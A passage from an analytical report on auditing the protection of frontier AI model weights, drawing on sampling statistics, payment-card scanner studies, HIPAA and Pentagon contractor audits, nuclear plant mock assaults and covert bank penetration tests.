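The auditor can use this formula to work out what a clean sample rules out. With n = 25, the probability of a clean sample falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 0.113. If more than about 11% of the accounts were faulty, a clean sample would occur less than one time in 20, so 11% is the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty accounts. For 1,000 accounts, that bound is about 110 faulty ones. Lowering the bound to 1% in a large population would require 299 clean results.

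Now suppose that five of the 1,000 accounts are faulty, perhaps because they belong to people who have left the company. A random sample of 25 would miss all five about 88% of the time. The auditor would have to test about 450 accounts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, the auditor might miss the others unless finding one led to a wider search.

Sampling is good at estimating rates. An auditor checking whether a company's invoices are broadly accurate may accept a fault rate of 0.5%. At the same rate, five of every 1,000 accounts with access to model weights would be left open, and an attacker may need only one of them.

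If one account in the sample of 25 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 11% to about 18%. The best single estimate is 4%, or 40 accounts out of 1,000. A developer that fixes only that account and closes the finding has probably left dozens of others unfixed. The auditor needs to find out why the account failed and look for others with the same problem.

These calculations assume that the auditor chooses at random from a complete list, because an account missing from the list cannot enter the sample. Auditors often choose items by judgement instead, for example by concentrating on administrators. This may well find more serious faults than a random draw, but the formula then no longer gives a bound for the other accounts. If the developer picks the items, a clean result is very weak evidence.

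A sensible auditor would combine full checks with sampling. If only thirty accounts can read the weights, the auditor can check all thirty and sample other, less sensitive accounts. Sampling is harder to avoid for things like copy requests or software updates, which may number many thousands a year.

### Many routes to the same file

A thief can choose between methods as well as accounts. RAND's SL3 list addresses 31 attack vectors. If each is a separate, independent route to the weights and has a 99% chance of being closed, the chance that all 31 are closed is 0.99^31, or about 73%. That leaves about a 27% chance that at least one is open. For a 95% chance that all are closed, each route would need a more than 99.8% chance of being closed.

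The figure of 0.99 is only an illustration, and the routes are unlikely to be independent. An overworked security team or a flawed login system could leave several open at once. If all 31 routes always opened and closed together, they would all be closed with probability 0.99. If no two were ever open at the same time, that probability would be 0.69. Any other pattern gives a probability between these two. Shared causes therefore make it more likely that every route is closed, but when a shared cause opens routes, a thief may have many ways in.

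The calculation also assumes that a thief who finds an open route will reach the weights and get them out. Layered defences are meant to prevent this. Suppose a thief using any of the 31 routes must also get past a limit on outgoing data, which works with a probability of 0.9, independently of everything else. A theft then requires both an open route and a failed limit, which has a probability of 0.27 × 0.1, or about 3%.

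Layers of protection are more likely to fail together when their failures share a cause. A thief who steals an administrator's account might be able to use it both to reach the weights and to lift the limit. In the worst case, the limit fails only when a route is also open, and the probability of an open route and a failed limit together rises from 3% to 10%. Someone who carries out a disk drive avoids the limit entirely. An auditor who tests each layer separately could pass both without noticing that one account controls them, so it helps to ask who administers each layer and what the layers have in common.

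### Flawed shops with valid certificates

The bounds so far hold only if the auditor recognises every fault in the sample. If a test catches only half of the faults, the upper bound on the fault rate from a clean sample of 25 doubles to about 23%. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) measured how much real checks miss.

One study examined the scanning services that check online shops for compliance with PCI DSS. A service sends requests to the shop's website from outside and looks for known weaknesses. Shops need a scan every quarter and fill in a questionnaire about their own security. On-site audits generally apply only to businesses with more than a million card transactions a year, so most online shops never have one.

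The researchers built a working online shop from open-source software and planted 35 flaws in it. An outside scan could detect 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. No outside scan could detect the other six of the 35, which concerned storage, such as keeping card security codes in the database.

The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services, four of which the card industry's council had approved. Each service first scanned the shop with all the flaws in place. To find the fewest repairs that would earn a certificate, they fixed only what that service demanded and had it scan the shop again.

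| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Two services using the same scanning system | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Fourth approved service | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| First unapproved service | No | 16 | 20 |
| Second unapproved service | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws, partly because they missed some of them. None reported that the shop sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection. None found the two planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send commands to the database through a login page, even though each service sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, many designed to find such flaws.

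All six services noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The council's guidelines recommend an automatic failure for this, but four services listed it as a minor point and certified the shop anyway. The weakness was in how the services applied the rules, so a better scanner would not have helped. The best-performing service also reported an SQL injection flaw that did not exist, and the researchers had to change the shop's code to get its certificate.

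Six services are a small sample, and two of them shared a scanning system, so Rahaman and colleagues rightly do not conclude that unapproved services are worse in general. The result is still strong evidence about the certificates, because the researchers knew exactly which flaws were present. An ordinary audit can't be checked this way, because nobody has a full list of the faults the auditor should have found.

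The team next tested 1,203 live shops with a scanner it wrote itself. The scanner ran 17 of the tests, leaving out any that might disrupt a working site. In May 2019, 94% of the shops had at least one flaw, and 86% had at least one that should have prevented certification. The researchers checked the results for 100 of the sites by hand and found one false alarm.

The 86% figure needs some care because the researchers could not confirm that each shop had passed a scan. They assumed that most had, because banks require it. One flaw also accounts for much of the total. About 63% of the shops loaded scripts from other sites without checking that nobody had altered them, and only one of the six commercial services had detected this flaw in the test shop. More direct dangers were less common. For example, 14% of the shops did not redirect visitors from unencrypted to encrypted connections, and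 5% exposed their database port to the internet. The researchers did not examine how many shops had suffered a theft.

Planting flaws could also help test the auditors of AI developers. With the consent of a senior person at the company, an overseer could create a few unauthorised accounts or stray dummy files and count how many the auditor finds. The card industry's council already tests scanning services on sites with known flaws before approving the services. It told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests so that services cannot learn the answers.

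### Checking everything, continuously

Software can compare all 1,000 accounts with the approved list as easily as 25. This would find all five former employees' accounts and eliminate sampling error. Running the software every day also avoids the weakness of a report that covers a single date. To make such checks easier to build, NIST (2021) offered a draft of its revised assessment procedures in machine-readable formats, including one designed for security controls.

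Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP uses automated network scans to find weaknesses and decide where to follow up, which reduces the work for overseers and companies. Saving labour matters because the programme has struggled to keep up with the number of cloud providers seeking authorisation, and the delays have led some agencies to use services that had not been authorised.

Under the control guidance, which FedRAMP has matched to a May 2026 version of the NIST catalogue, a cloud provider must have a monitoring strategy that sets out what it will measure and how often, and must keep assessing its controls between formal audits. FedRAMP has separate rules for "Continuous Collaborative Monitoring" and for reporting significant changes. The NIST catalogue lets organisations decide how often to check compliance with their policies on user-installed software, but FedRAMP specifies "continuously".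 The guidance also includes a control that requires automated tools to locate specified kinds of information on a provider's systems.

A similar tool could search the developer's network every night for files with the size or format of model weights and compare them with the list of permitted copies. It might find a forgotten checkpoint on a server that no sample would have included. The search would cover only machines connected to the tool, so the developer would still need a complete inventory of its machines.

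The tool also finds only what someone has configured it to find. If it searches for large files, a thief can evade it by splitting the weights into small ones. The scanners that missed the planted SQL injection flaws were also automated, and running them every hour would still have missed those flaws.

Some requirements are hard to turn into automated checks. Rahaman and colleagues reviewed the 340 questions in the PCI DSS questionnaire for merchants who store card data. They classified 271 as questions about company policies or application capabilities, which an outside scanner could not verify. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69, or about 9% of the whole questionnaire. Software with access to a company's internal systems could check more, such as how it stores passwords. It could also confirm that two people approved every copy of the weights, but it would have trouble determining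 whether the second person had read the request.

The speed of detection also matters. A one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second, so a nightly check might correctly report an unauthorised account several hours after a thief had used it to take the weights.

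## Whether audited organisations are better protected

An audit protects an organisation only if it leads the organisation to follow more of the rules and following them makes a successful attack less likely. A company may ignore the auditor's findings, or it may fix every problem the auditor finds and still lose its data by a route that the rules don't cover.

Suppose audits raise the share of organisations that meet the requirements from c₀ to c₁, and meeting them lowers an organisation's yearly chance of a serious breach from r₀ to r₁. The average chance of a breach then falls by:

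(c₁ − c₀) × (r₀ − r₁)

If audits raise compliance from 20% to 60%, and compliance cuts an organisation's chance of a breach from 4% to 3%, the average chance across organisations falls from 3.8% to 3.4%. Audits prevent no breaches if they don't raise compliance or if compliance doesn't reduce the chance of a breach.

Researchers would need about 34,000 audited organisations and 34,000 unaudited ones to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size within a year, at the usual 5% significance level. The first bracket is much easier to measure, and audits of American health care organisations and defence contractors give some evidence about it.

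### Health care organisations

HIPAA's Security Rule requires health care organisations to analyse the risks to electronic patient records and reduce them to a reasonable level. Since 2009 the law has required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to audit compliance periodically. The *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2020) gives the results for 166 health care providers, health plans and clearinghouses, and for 41 of their contractors, such as billing companies. The office chose them at random from pools built to represent different kinds of organisation.

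It checked risk analysis and risk management at 63 of the 166 and at all 41 contractors. These were desk audits. Each organisation had ten business days to upload its policies and evidence, and the auditors scored the documents from 1 (in compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt to comply).

| Requirement | Organisations audited | Met or substantially met (1–2) | Minimal effort (3) | Negligible effort (4) | No serious attempt (5) |
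|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis, health care organisations | 63 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 |
| Risk management, health care organisations | 63 | 4 | 15 | 28 | 16 |
| Risk analysis, contractors | 41 | 7 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| Risk management, contractors | 41 | 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 |

Only 14% of the health care organisations substantially met the requirement to analyse their risks, and 6% substantially met the requirement to manage them. The other 103 organisations, which the office audited on privacy and breach notification, did far better on simple duties. About 73% of them scored 1 or 2 for posting their privacy notice prominently online, and 71% did so for notifying patients of breaches on time. Averaging the scores across all the rules would have hidden the sector's poor results on security.

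Some organisations sent irrelevant files, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage. Others sent template policy manuals with no sign that they had adapted or used them. Some had planned to use encryption but had not installed it.

A low score doesn't prove weak security, because an organisation may have good defences and poor paperwork. Of the 56 organisations that responded to the draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the request for documents. An organisation with weak defences may also score well, because an auditor can read its risk analysis without inspecting any of its servers.

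The office tested for these two weaknesses again because it had found them in its first round of audits, in 2011 and 2012. The first round had evidently not fixed them across the sector. But it covered only 115 organisations, and the office drew a new sample for the second round, so the results do not show whether the organisations audited in the first round had improved.

*The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2024) reviewed the whole programme and found that its audits had assessed only eight of the 180 requirements in the audit protocol. Two of the eight concerned security, and both were administrative. None concerned physical or technical safeguards, so an auditor could finish without testing whether a hospital locked its server room or controlled who could log in.

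The Office for Civil Rights also did little to follow up on its audits. It did not require organisations to correct the problems its auditors found, or check whether they had. It identified more than 70 organisations with serious problems but opened compliance reviews in three cases, only one of them about security. As of June 2024 it had done no audits since 2017, which it attributed to a lack of money.

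The office replied that the audits were voluntary and meant to help organisations rather than punish them, and that requiring corrections could discourage organisations from taking part. It also argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of fixing a problem. The HHS Office of Inspector General disagreed, because an organisation that has paid a penalty still has to comply with the rules. The two offices never settled this disagreement. By the end of July 2026, the inspector general's office had closed three of its four recommendations as implemented, including one to cover physical and technical safeguards. It closed the fourth, on ensuring that organisations correct deficiencies promptly, as unimplemented.

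According to its page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, the office planned to audit 50 organisations in the next round on the security provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware. It also prepared a survey asking the organisations it audited in 2016 and 2017 whether the audits had changed what they did. The answers may be useful, but the organisations would be reporting on themselves, years after the audits. Visiting a random selection of the audited organisations would have been a better test.

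### Defence contractors

Pentagon contracts require companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information on their own networks to implement a set of NIST security requirements. Until about 2020, the offices that awarded the contracts had no process for verifying that companies had done so, and in effect took a company's signature on the contract as proof.

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out how well this worked. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2019) selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out, for instance because a contract had expired or involved no sensitive information. The auditors assessed the remaining nine and a tenth company from an earlier audit. One of the ten kept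 its information on government equipment, so the findings about controls concern nine companies.

| Weakness | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Computers or accounts did not lock soon enough | 8 |
| No consistent multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) | 7 |
| Weak passwords allowed | 7 |
| Known flaws not fixed in time | 6 |
| Data on USB drives and discs not protected | 6 |
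| Activity logs not produced or reviewed | 3 |
| Access not limited to what each person's job required | 3 |
| Network flaws not identified | 2 |
| Physical security controls missing | 2 |
| Outside network security supplier not supervised | 1 |
| Security incidents not tracked | 1 |

The summary lists seven companies with multifactor authentication problems, but the detailed findings list all nine. Two did not use it on their networks, and seven did not use it on every workstation. Not all eight companies with slow locking had broken a rule, because NIST's requirement sets no time limit. The auditors compared the companies with a 15-minute standard that applies only to the Pentagon's own systems.

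Every company the auditors tested had weaknesses, even though each had accepted a contract that required the safeguards. The inspector general did not choose the sample statistically, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for all 12,075 companies. The results still show that signing the contract was poor evidence that a company's safeguards worked. The companies often gave mundane explanations. At one, computers locked only after an hour because employees had complained about typing their passwords too often. Another thought that the guards and locks at its building made multifactor authentication unnecessary.

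The audit did lead to some changes while it was under way. One company introduced multifactor authentication across its network, and another shortened the time before its computers locked. The tenth company, which the inspector general calls Contractor H, allows a rough before-and-after comparison. A report in March 2018 had found that the company let staff copy sensitive data to unapproved devices, did not supervise the supplier that guarded its network, and did not review activity logs. When the auditors checked again in November, the first two problems remained. The company had bought a tool for the logs but had set it up on only 18 of more than 200 machines.

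This case covers only one company over eight months. It is consistent with a modest view of the first effect, in which an audit gets repairs started but does not ensure that anyone finishes them. It also shows that the wording of a finding matters, because an auditor who asked only whether Contractor H had a logging tool would have marked the finding as resolved.

### The move to outside assessment

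The Pentagon then tried to replace trust with checks through an interim rule of September 2020, which required contracting officers to verify that companies had implemented the NIST requirements. However, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* noted that the rule applied only to new contracts and to those extended after November 2020.

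The larger reform was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. In its first phase, the Pentagon can require companies to assess themselves. The second phase would have required many contractors to be assessed by an independent firm from 10 November 2026. On 13 July, the Pentagon suspended that phase and began a 60-day review. On 3 September, it ordered contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessment from existing contracts and open solicitations, as reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The underlying security requirements stayed in force. Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, quotes the head of one technology firm warning contractors not to read the pause as the end of the programme.

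Cost was the main official reason. The Pentagon cited estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself. If the two groups of businesses are comparable, about two thirds of the expense would remain without the outside assessor. A shortage of assessors was also a problem. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reported that there were around 100, when experts thought the programme needed thousands.

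Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave another reason at a conference in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, describing compliance as a check at one point in time. That is a fair criticism of any certificate, but it applies at least as much to the self-assessments that remain. The 2019 audit had found companies' own assurances unreliable, and the suspension means the Pentagon is relying on them again for now.

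The pause also hints at what companies do when an outside check is paused. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey of contractors by Redspin, a CMMC assessment firm. About 78% were still working towards certification or already had it, while 22% had delayed or slowed down. About a fifth had paused spending on certification, but for each of several security technologies, at least three quarters reported no change in spending.

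If those answers are accurate, companies treat the certificate and the security work as partly separate purchases. I don't put much weight on them, because the respondents were describing their own conduct soon after the pause and the surveyor has an interest in the result. Some respondents still had to satisfy a larger contractor, whatever the Pentagon required.

### Records and practice

The accounting scholar Michael Power explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) how an organisation's records can stop reflecting its work. Auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they examine the system that is supposed to control it. The organisation learns what they look at and produces more of it. The records can then improve year after year and reassure outsiders while the work stays the same.

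In the health care audits, for example, many of the organisations with some evidence of risk management submitted documents they had kept for a different government programme, which paid incentives for using electronic records. The documents were genuine but covered only the patient data in certified record systems, and the organisations offered them as proof of broader risk management.

A company's systems can also fall short of its own policy. One defence contractor's plan required staff to fix serious flaws within 48 hours. The auditors' scans showed five such flaws still open between August and December 2018, which a review of the plan alone would have missed.

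Power's argument also applies to overseers. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the Office for Civil Rights had fulfilled its legal duty to carry out periodic audits, but that its oversight was not effective at improving security.

Records can still be useful, because writing down risks can force an organisation to think about them. One small health care provider went from an inadequate risk analysis in 2010 to a comprehensive one in 2015. When auditing the protection of model weights, auditors should check documents against the machines they describe wherever possible. For example, if a developer's policy is that staff delete checkpoints after thirty days, the auditor should search the storage for older ones.

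### From conformity to less harm

Even a company that does what its records say is better protected only if the required controls stop attacks. In 2018 the Pentagon's chief information officer said that basic precautions, such as fixing known flaws, would prevent the overwhelming majority of incidents. This is compatible with Davies's remark that compliance is not security, because most incidents may involve attackers who try a familiar method and move on if it fails, while the few attackers who matter most for frontier models may be more persistent.

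To measure the benefit of an audit, researchers need to separate its effect from the kind of organisation that gets one. In workplace safety, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) did this by studying inspections that a regulator had assigned at random, and found that they reduced injuries. Careful and careless firms had the same chance of being inspected, so the result is good evidence that outside checks can reduce harm.

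Evidence from safety inspections applies only partly to theft because a thief, unlike a hazard, can look for the gap that the inspector missed. Suppose a factory has ten equally dangerous machines and puts guards on nine after an inspection. Injuries should fall by about 90%. If a developer has ten equally easy routes to its weights and closes nine, a thief who tries one at random and gives up will also fail 90% of the time, but a thief who tries all ten will still get in.

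The result on injuries is therefore a better guide to protection against amateurs and opportunists (RAND's OC1 and OC2) than against states. Closing nine routes may still help against a stronger attacker, because finding the tenth takes time and gives the security team more chances to notice. But a study of accidents cannot show how large that benefit is.

Security overseers could still use random assignment. When there are too few assessors to audit every company at once, a lottery could decide which companies go first. A year later, researchers could scan both those companies and the ones that had to wait for unpatched flaws or open accounts. Such a study would measure conformity more than harm, but it would avoid the bias of comparing companies that volunteer for audits with those that don't.

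### Why breach counts mislead

Three problems make it hard to judge whether audited companies are safer by comparing how many breaches they and unaudited companies report.

Selection can bias comparisons between audited and unaudited companies. Companies that seek a certificate voluntarily may already take security seriously, which makes the certificate look effective. When an overseer audits companies after complaints or breaches, the bias is reversed, because it audits the companies with the most trouble.

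Differences in detection can reverse the result. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 companies, one unaudited and one audited. Attackers succeed 100 times against the unaudited companies, which notice 30% of the breaches and so report 30. Audits cut successful attacks on the other group to 60, but better logs let those companies notice 70%, so they report 42. The audited group therefore reports 40% more breaches even though it had 40% fewer.

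The audits suggest that organisations vary greatly in how well they detect breaches. Of the 41 health care contractors, 32 said they had never had a breach of patient data, but many such firms told the Office for Civil Rights that they did not know they had to report breaches. Three of the nine defence contractors did not produce or review the logs that might have revealed an intruder. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 defence contractors reported 248 security incidents and could not determine whether 84 of them involved private information.

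The third difficulty is that some thefts are never discovered, and this problem is worst for model weights. Victims of ransomware learn of the attack because the attacker demands payment. A state that copies the weights has every reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer still has the original, so no missing file reveals the theft.

These problems also affect the trend that prompted the inspector general's review of the HIPAA audits. Reported breaches affecting 500 or more people rose by 87% between 2016 and 2022. This rise was a good reason to ask whether the audits worked, but it is not evidence that they failed, because there was no comparison group and attacks on hospitals may have grown for other reasons.

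Mitch and colleagues could not say which existing regimes protect best because usable data is lacking. They still rate a government-enforced regime for AI developers highest on security and self-regulation lowest, because a government regime would have the strongest legal authority, cover every high-risk developer and be able to set the highest bar. These are sensible reasons to expect more conformity to stricter rules, but the ranking includes no measurements of how many thefts those rules would prevent.

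### Too few thefts to count

There are far fewer frontier developers than hospitals or defence contractors, which number in the thousands. Suppose there are ten frontier developers and none has a known theft of its weights in five years. That gives 50 developer-years without a known theft. By the same formula as for the auditor's clean sample, the 95% upper bound on each developer's yearly chance of theft is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. At that rate, there would be a 45% chance each year that at least one of the ten loses its weights. If developers notice only half of all thefts, that chance rises to about 71%.

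Comparing audited with unaudited developers is harder still. Suppose five of the ten have audits and the audits make no difference. If one theft comes to light, there is an even chance that the victim is unaudited. Even four thefts, all from unaudited developers, would happen by chance about 6% of the time. A fifth would lower that to 3%, but only after the weights of five frontier models had been stolen.

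Past frequency may also be a poor guide to the future. A state that saw little reason to steal last year's model may make stealing the next one a top priority, and developers change their systems between models. Waiting for more data would not fully solve this, because the older data would describe different targets and defences.

An overseer can still measure things that happen before a theft. It can record how long developers take to fix a fault, whether the repair reaches every machine, and whether the same fault returns at the next audit. It can also stage mock attacks, as overseers of nuclear plants do, and see how far the attackers get.

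## Testing security by staged attack

A staged attack tests how well an organisation's defences work together, which is hard to judge from a list of working controls. US nuclear plants have defended themselves against mock assaults since 1991. Banks in Britain and the European Union let hired testers attack their live computer systems without warning most of the people who defend them. Frontier developers could borrow from both, but they would have to avoid tests that are so easy or so rare that weak defences look strong.

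### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each commercial nuclear plant it licenses to be able to defend itself against the attacking force described in a *design basis threat*. The description includes the force's size, training, weapons and tactics, and the NRC keeps the details from the public. It serves much the same purpose as one of RAND's attacker classes, because guards and testers both use it to determine how strong an attack the plant has to withstand.

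It also reflects what the NRC thinks it can fairly ask of a company. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) reports that the NRC described its 2003 revision as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. A plant could therefore win every exercise and still be unable to stop a larger force.

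Federal law requires a force-on-force exercise at each plant at least once every three years. The interval used to be eight years, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) recounts. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the inspections worked in 2025, and NRC staff give more detail in a background paper:

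1. **Planning week.** Inspectors tour the site, study its defence plan and play through attacks on a mock-up of the plant. With help from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios aimed at possible weak points.
2. **Two weeks' interval.** The mock attackers rehearse. The plant prepares the simulations and can object to anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.
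3. **Exercise week.** The attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use laser equipment in place of live ammunition. The plant's normal guards stay on duty while a second group of guards fights the exercise.
4. **Review.** Inspectors judge the result and the plant's own critique of it, and check that the plant has recorded its weaknesses for repair.

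Two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium also have to defend against theft. Defending against theft is the closest nuclear equivalent to protecting model weights, although a facility can discover a theft by counting its uranium.

The exercises in 2025 had these results:

| Result | Meaning | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers "destroyed" some of the equipment they needed, but not all of it | 1 |
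| Ineffective | The guards failed to protect the target | 2 |
| Indeterminate | An anomaly, such as a mistake in running the exercise, made the outcome impossible to judge | 0 |

The NRC held 18 inspections with two planned exercises each. Bad weather cancelled two exercises and a lapse in government funding cancelled a third, which left 33. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, with no more than two in any year.

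NRC staff write that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents, even at plants that have already been through several inspections and exercises. In some cases, inspectors saw guards move in ways that put them at risk of shooting one another. This is good evidence for adding staged attacks to a conformity audit, although it comes from the agency that ran the exercises.

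### What follows a failed exercise

A plant that fails an exercise has to fix the problem. If the weakness is significant, the plant adds temporary protection until it completes a permanent repair. The NRC gives the failure a colour rating, and all eight ineffective exercises since 2018 received Green, the lowest of four ratings, which means "very low" significance. Once the plant has corrected a Green finding, the NRC takes no further action. For more serious findings, it can add inspections or order the plant to shut down.

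A very low severity rating can make sense even when a plant's guards have failed to prevent simulated sabotage of a reactor. The inspectors design each attack to find weak points, and a heavy penalty would give plants a strong reason to argue for easier scenarios. Plants already dispute the scenarios under the present system.

NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed to reduce the consequences further. The staff wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", which they blamed for a "win or lose" mindset, and to stop treating a lost exercise as a violation in itself. They also wanted to let plants write the detailed scenarios, subject to NRC approval. The staff planned two more changes that did not need the commissioners' approval. They would adopt a scoring method, developed by the industry, that would cap how many features of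 the design basis threat a scenario could combine, and they would stop acting out some tactics that are difficult to simulate fairly.

The commissioners went further in April 2026. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approved the new treatment of results and the larger role for plants in writing scenarios. After the inspection cycle ending in 2028, each plant will run its own exercise and the NRC will only observe. Until then, the commissioners allowed one NRC-run exercise in each inspection. The staff had asked for two, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack.

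The main argument for the changes is efficiency. NRC staff estimated that their proposals would cut the work of the whole security inspection programme by 41% to 48%. The NRC also told the public that it would keep the authority to review and approve scenarios. Plants may be more willing to expose their own weaknesses if they don't expect to be cited for a violation as a result.

Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, objects that a plant running its own test has many chances to favour the defenders. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has pressed the NRC for stricter security for more than two decades. But the NRC staff's background paper supports much of the objection. It lists three protections against conflicts of interest (a separate mock attack force, standardised laser equipment, and scenarios written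 by the NRC), none of which applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise.

Even the separate attack force has ties to the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, manages one of its two teams, and two power companies manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both.

The commissioners told the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if security performance declines. A decline will be harder to notice without formal results, since the annual report to Congress will no longer include a count of lost exercises. An overseer could instead keep recording wins and losses but penalize only slow or incomplete repairs.

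### Covert tests of banks

A nuclear plant has to know in advance about a mock assault, partly so that guards don't fire live ammunition at the attackers. The exercise therefore can't show whether the guards would notice a real attack they weren't expecting. Financial regulators try to check this kind of readiness at banks with *threat-led penetration tests*, which most of the bank's staff do not know about.

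The Bank of England introduced its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed in 2018 with a common framework, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo such tests, normally at least once every three years.

The schemes differ in detail, but a test generally has four stages. First, the bank and its supervisor agree on which critical functions to test, such as payments, and which systems support them. The bank does not tell its security staff about the test, but a small control team inside the bank knows about it and can stop it if it threatens real services.

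Next, threat intelligence specialists study which groups might attack this bank, what those groups want and how they usually work, and turn this research into scenarios. A test for a bank that mainly fears criminal fraud will therefore differ from one for a payment system that a hostile state might want to disrupt.

The testers then attack for weeks or months. DORA requires them to use the live systems, because a copy built for testing may lack the real system's forgotten accounts and connections. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example by giving them an ordinary employee's access. This makes the test somewhat less realistic but lets the bank learn about its inner defences.

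Finally, the control team tells the defenders what happened. In a *purple team* exercise, testers and defenders then go through the attack together and work out which steps the defenders missed. The bank writes a repair plan, and its supervisor follows up. The tests have no pass mark, so a bank does not formally fail if the testers succeed.

DORA also limits how far a bank can test itself. The threat intelligence must come from outside the bank. A bank that uses its own testers must bring in external ones for at least every third test, and the largest banks may use only external testers. The NRC, by contrast, is moving toward more self-testing by nuclear plants. The nuclear industry has argued for years that plants can run honest exercises themselves.

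The Bank of England publishes summaries of the common weaknesses but not the results for individual banks. The summaries have repeatedly described ordinary problems, such as badly configured systems and poor control of passwords and access. A good conformity audit should also find many of these problems, but a staged attack can show which of them an intruder could combine to reach something critical, and whether anyone would notice.

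### Easier attackers and stronger defences

Early staged attacks on nuclear plants show how much the conditions of a test matter. By 1998, according to Lyman, 57 of the 68 plants then operating had been tested, and the attackers had achieved their goal at 27 of them (47%), even though the plants had strengthened their security for the exercises.

GAO, the congressional audit office, reviewed the reports on 80 exercises conducted up to September 2001. It found that plants used stronger defences during the exercises than on a normal day. The mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and some participants carried rubber guns, which made it hard to tell who had shot whom. The exercises also did not test the full design basis threat. The NRC replied that these issues were relatively minor and that GAO had overlooked changes made after the attacks of September 2001.

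All these conditions favoured the defenders, so the plants would probably have lost more often against the full threat. Lyman says security has improved significantly since then and about 5% to 10% of plants now fail each year. The improvement is probably real, but the tests have also changed, so the two failure rates aren't directly comparable.

A test can also leave out the most useful route for an attacker. For example, the NRC staff plan to stop simulating attacks through unattended openings, which are narrow pathways through a plant's security boundary. They argue that these simulations are unrealistic and that ordinary inspections can examine the openings instead. This may be reasonable, but defeating the mock attackers in a later test would not show that the guards could stop someone who used such an opening. A frontier developer might similarly exclude its main training cluster because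 a test could interrupt an expensive training run. If the cluster holds the newest weights, the test would not cover the weights a thief would most want.

### Warned guards at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs its own mock attacks. On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12 defended against four of these attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose two decisively, but they won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

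The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the defenders had watched the simulations of all four scenarios the day before the test. They would have known from certain events in the simulations which attack was starting. Both said this had not affected their actions. The inspector general concluded that the results were tainted and unreliable.

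The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said managers had leaked details of tests since the mid-1980s, such as which building and wall the attackers would choose. Witnesses also described guards who disabled the sensors that recorded simulated hits, and managers who replaced scheduled guards with better-prepared ones. The inspectors found no documents to confirm or refute these accounts. Two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything and suggested that colleagues had mistaken ordinary training on the site's most vulnerable areas for advance information. The inspector general found the witnesses credible, but the evidence for the older cases is much weaker than the evidence for the June 2003 test.

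The contractor that supplied the guards had also helped plan the tests, and its fee depended partly on its performance. The inspector general recommended that the government reconsider this arrangement. The simulations were useful because they provided a prediction to compare with the four wins, which would otherwise have looked like a good result.

Y-12 had a real intrusion nine years later, on 28 July 2012. Three anti-nuclear protesters reached the building that stores bomb-grade uranium, spray-painted slogans on it and splashed it with human blood. The local news site Oak Ridge Today reported that a critical camera had been broken for about six months, and that the guards mistook the protesters' hammering for maintenance work. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found several failures, including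 inept responses to alarms.

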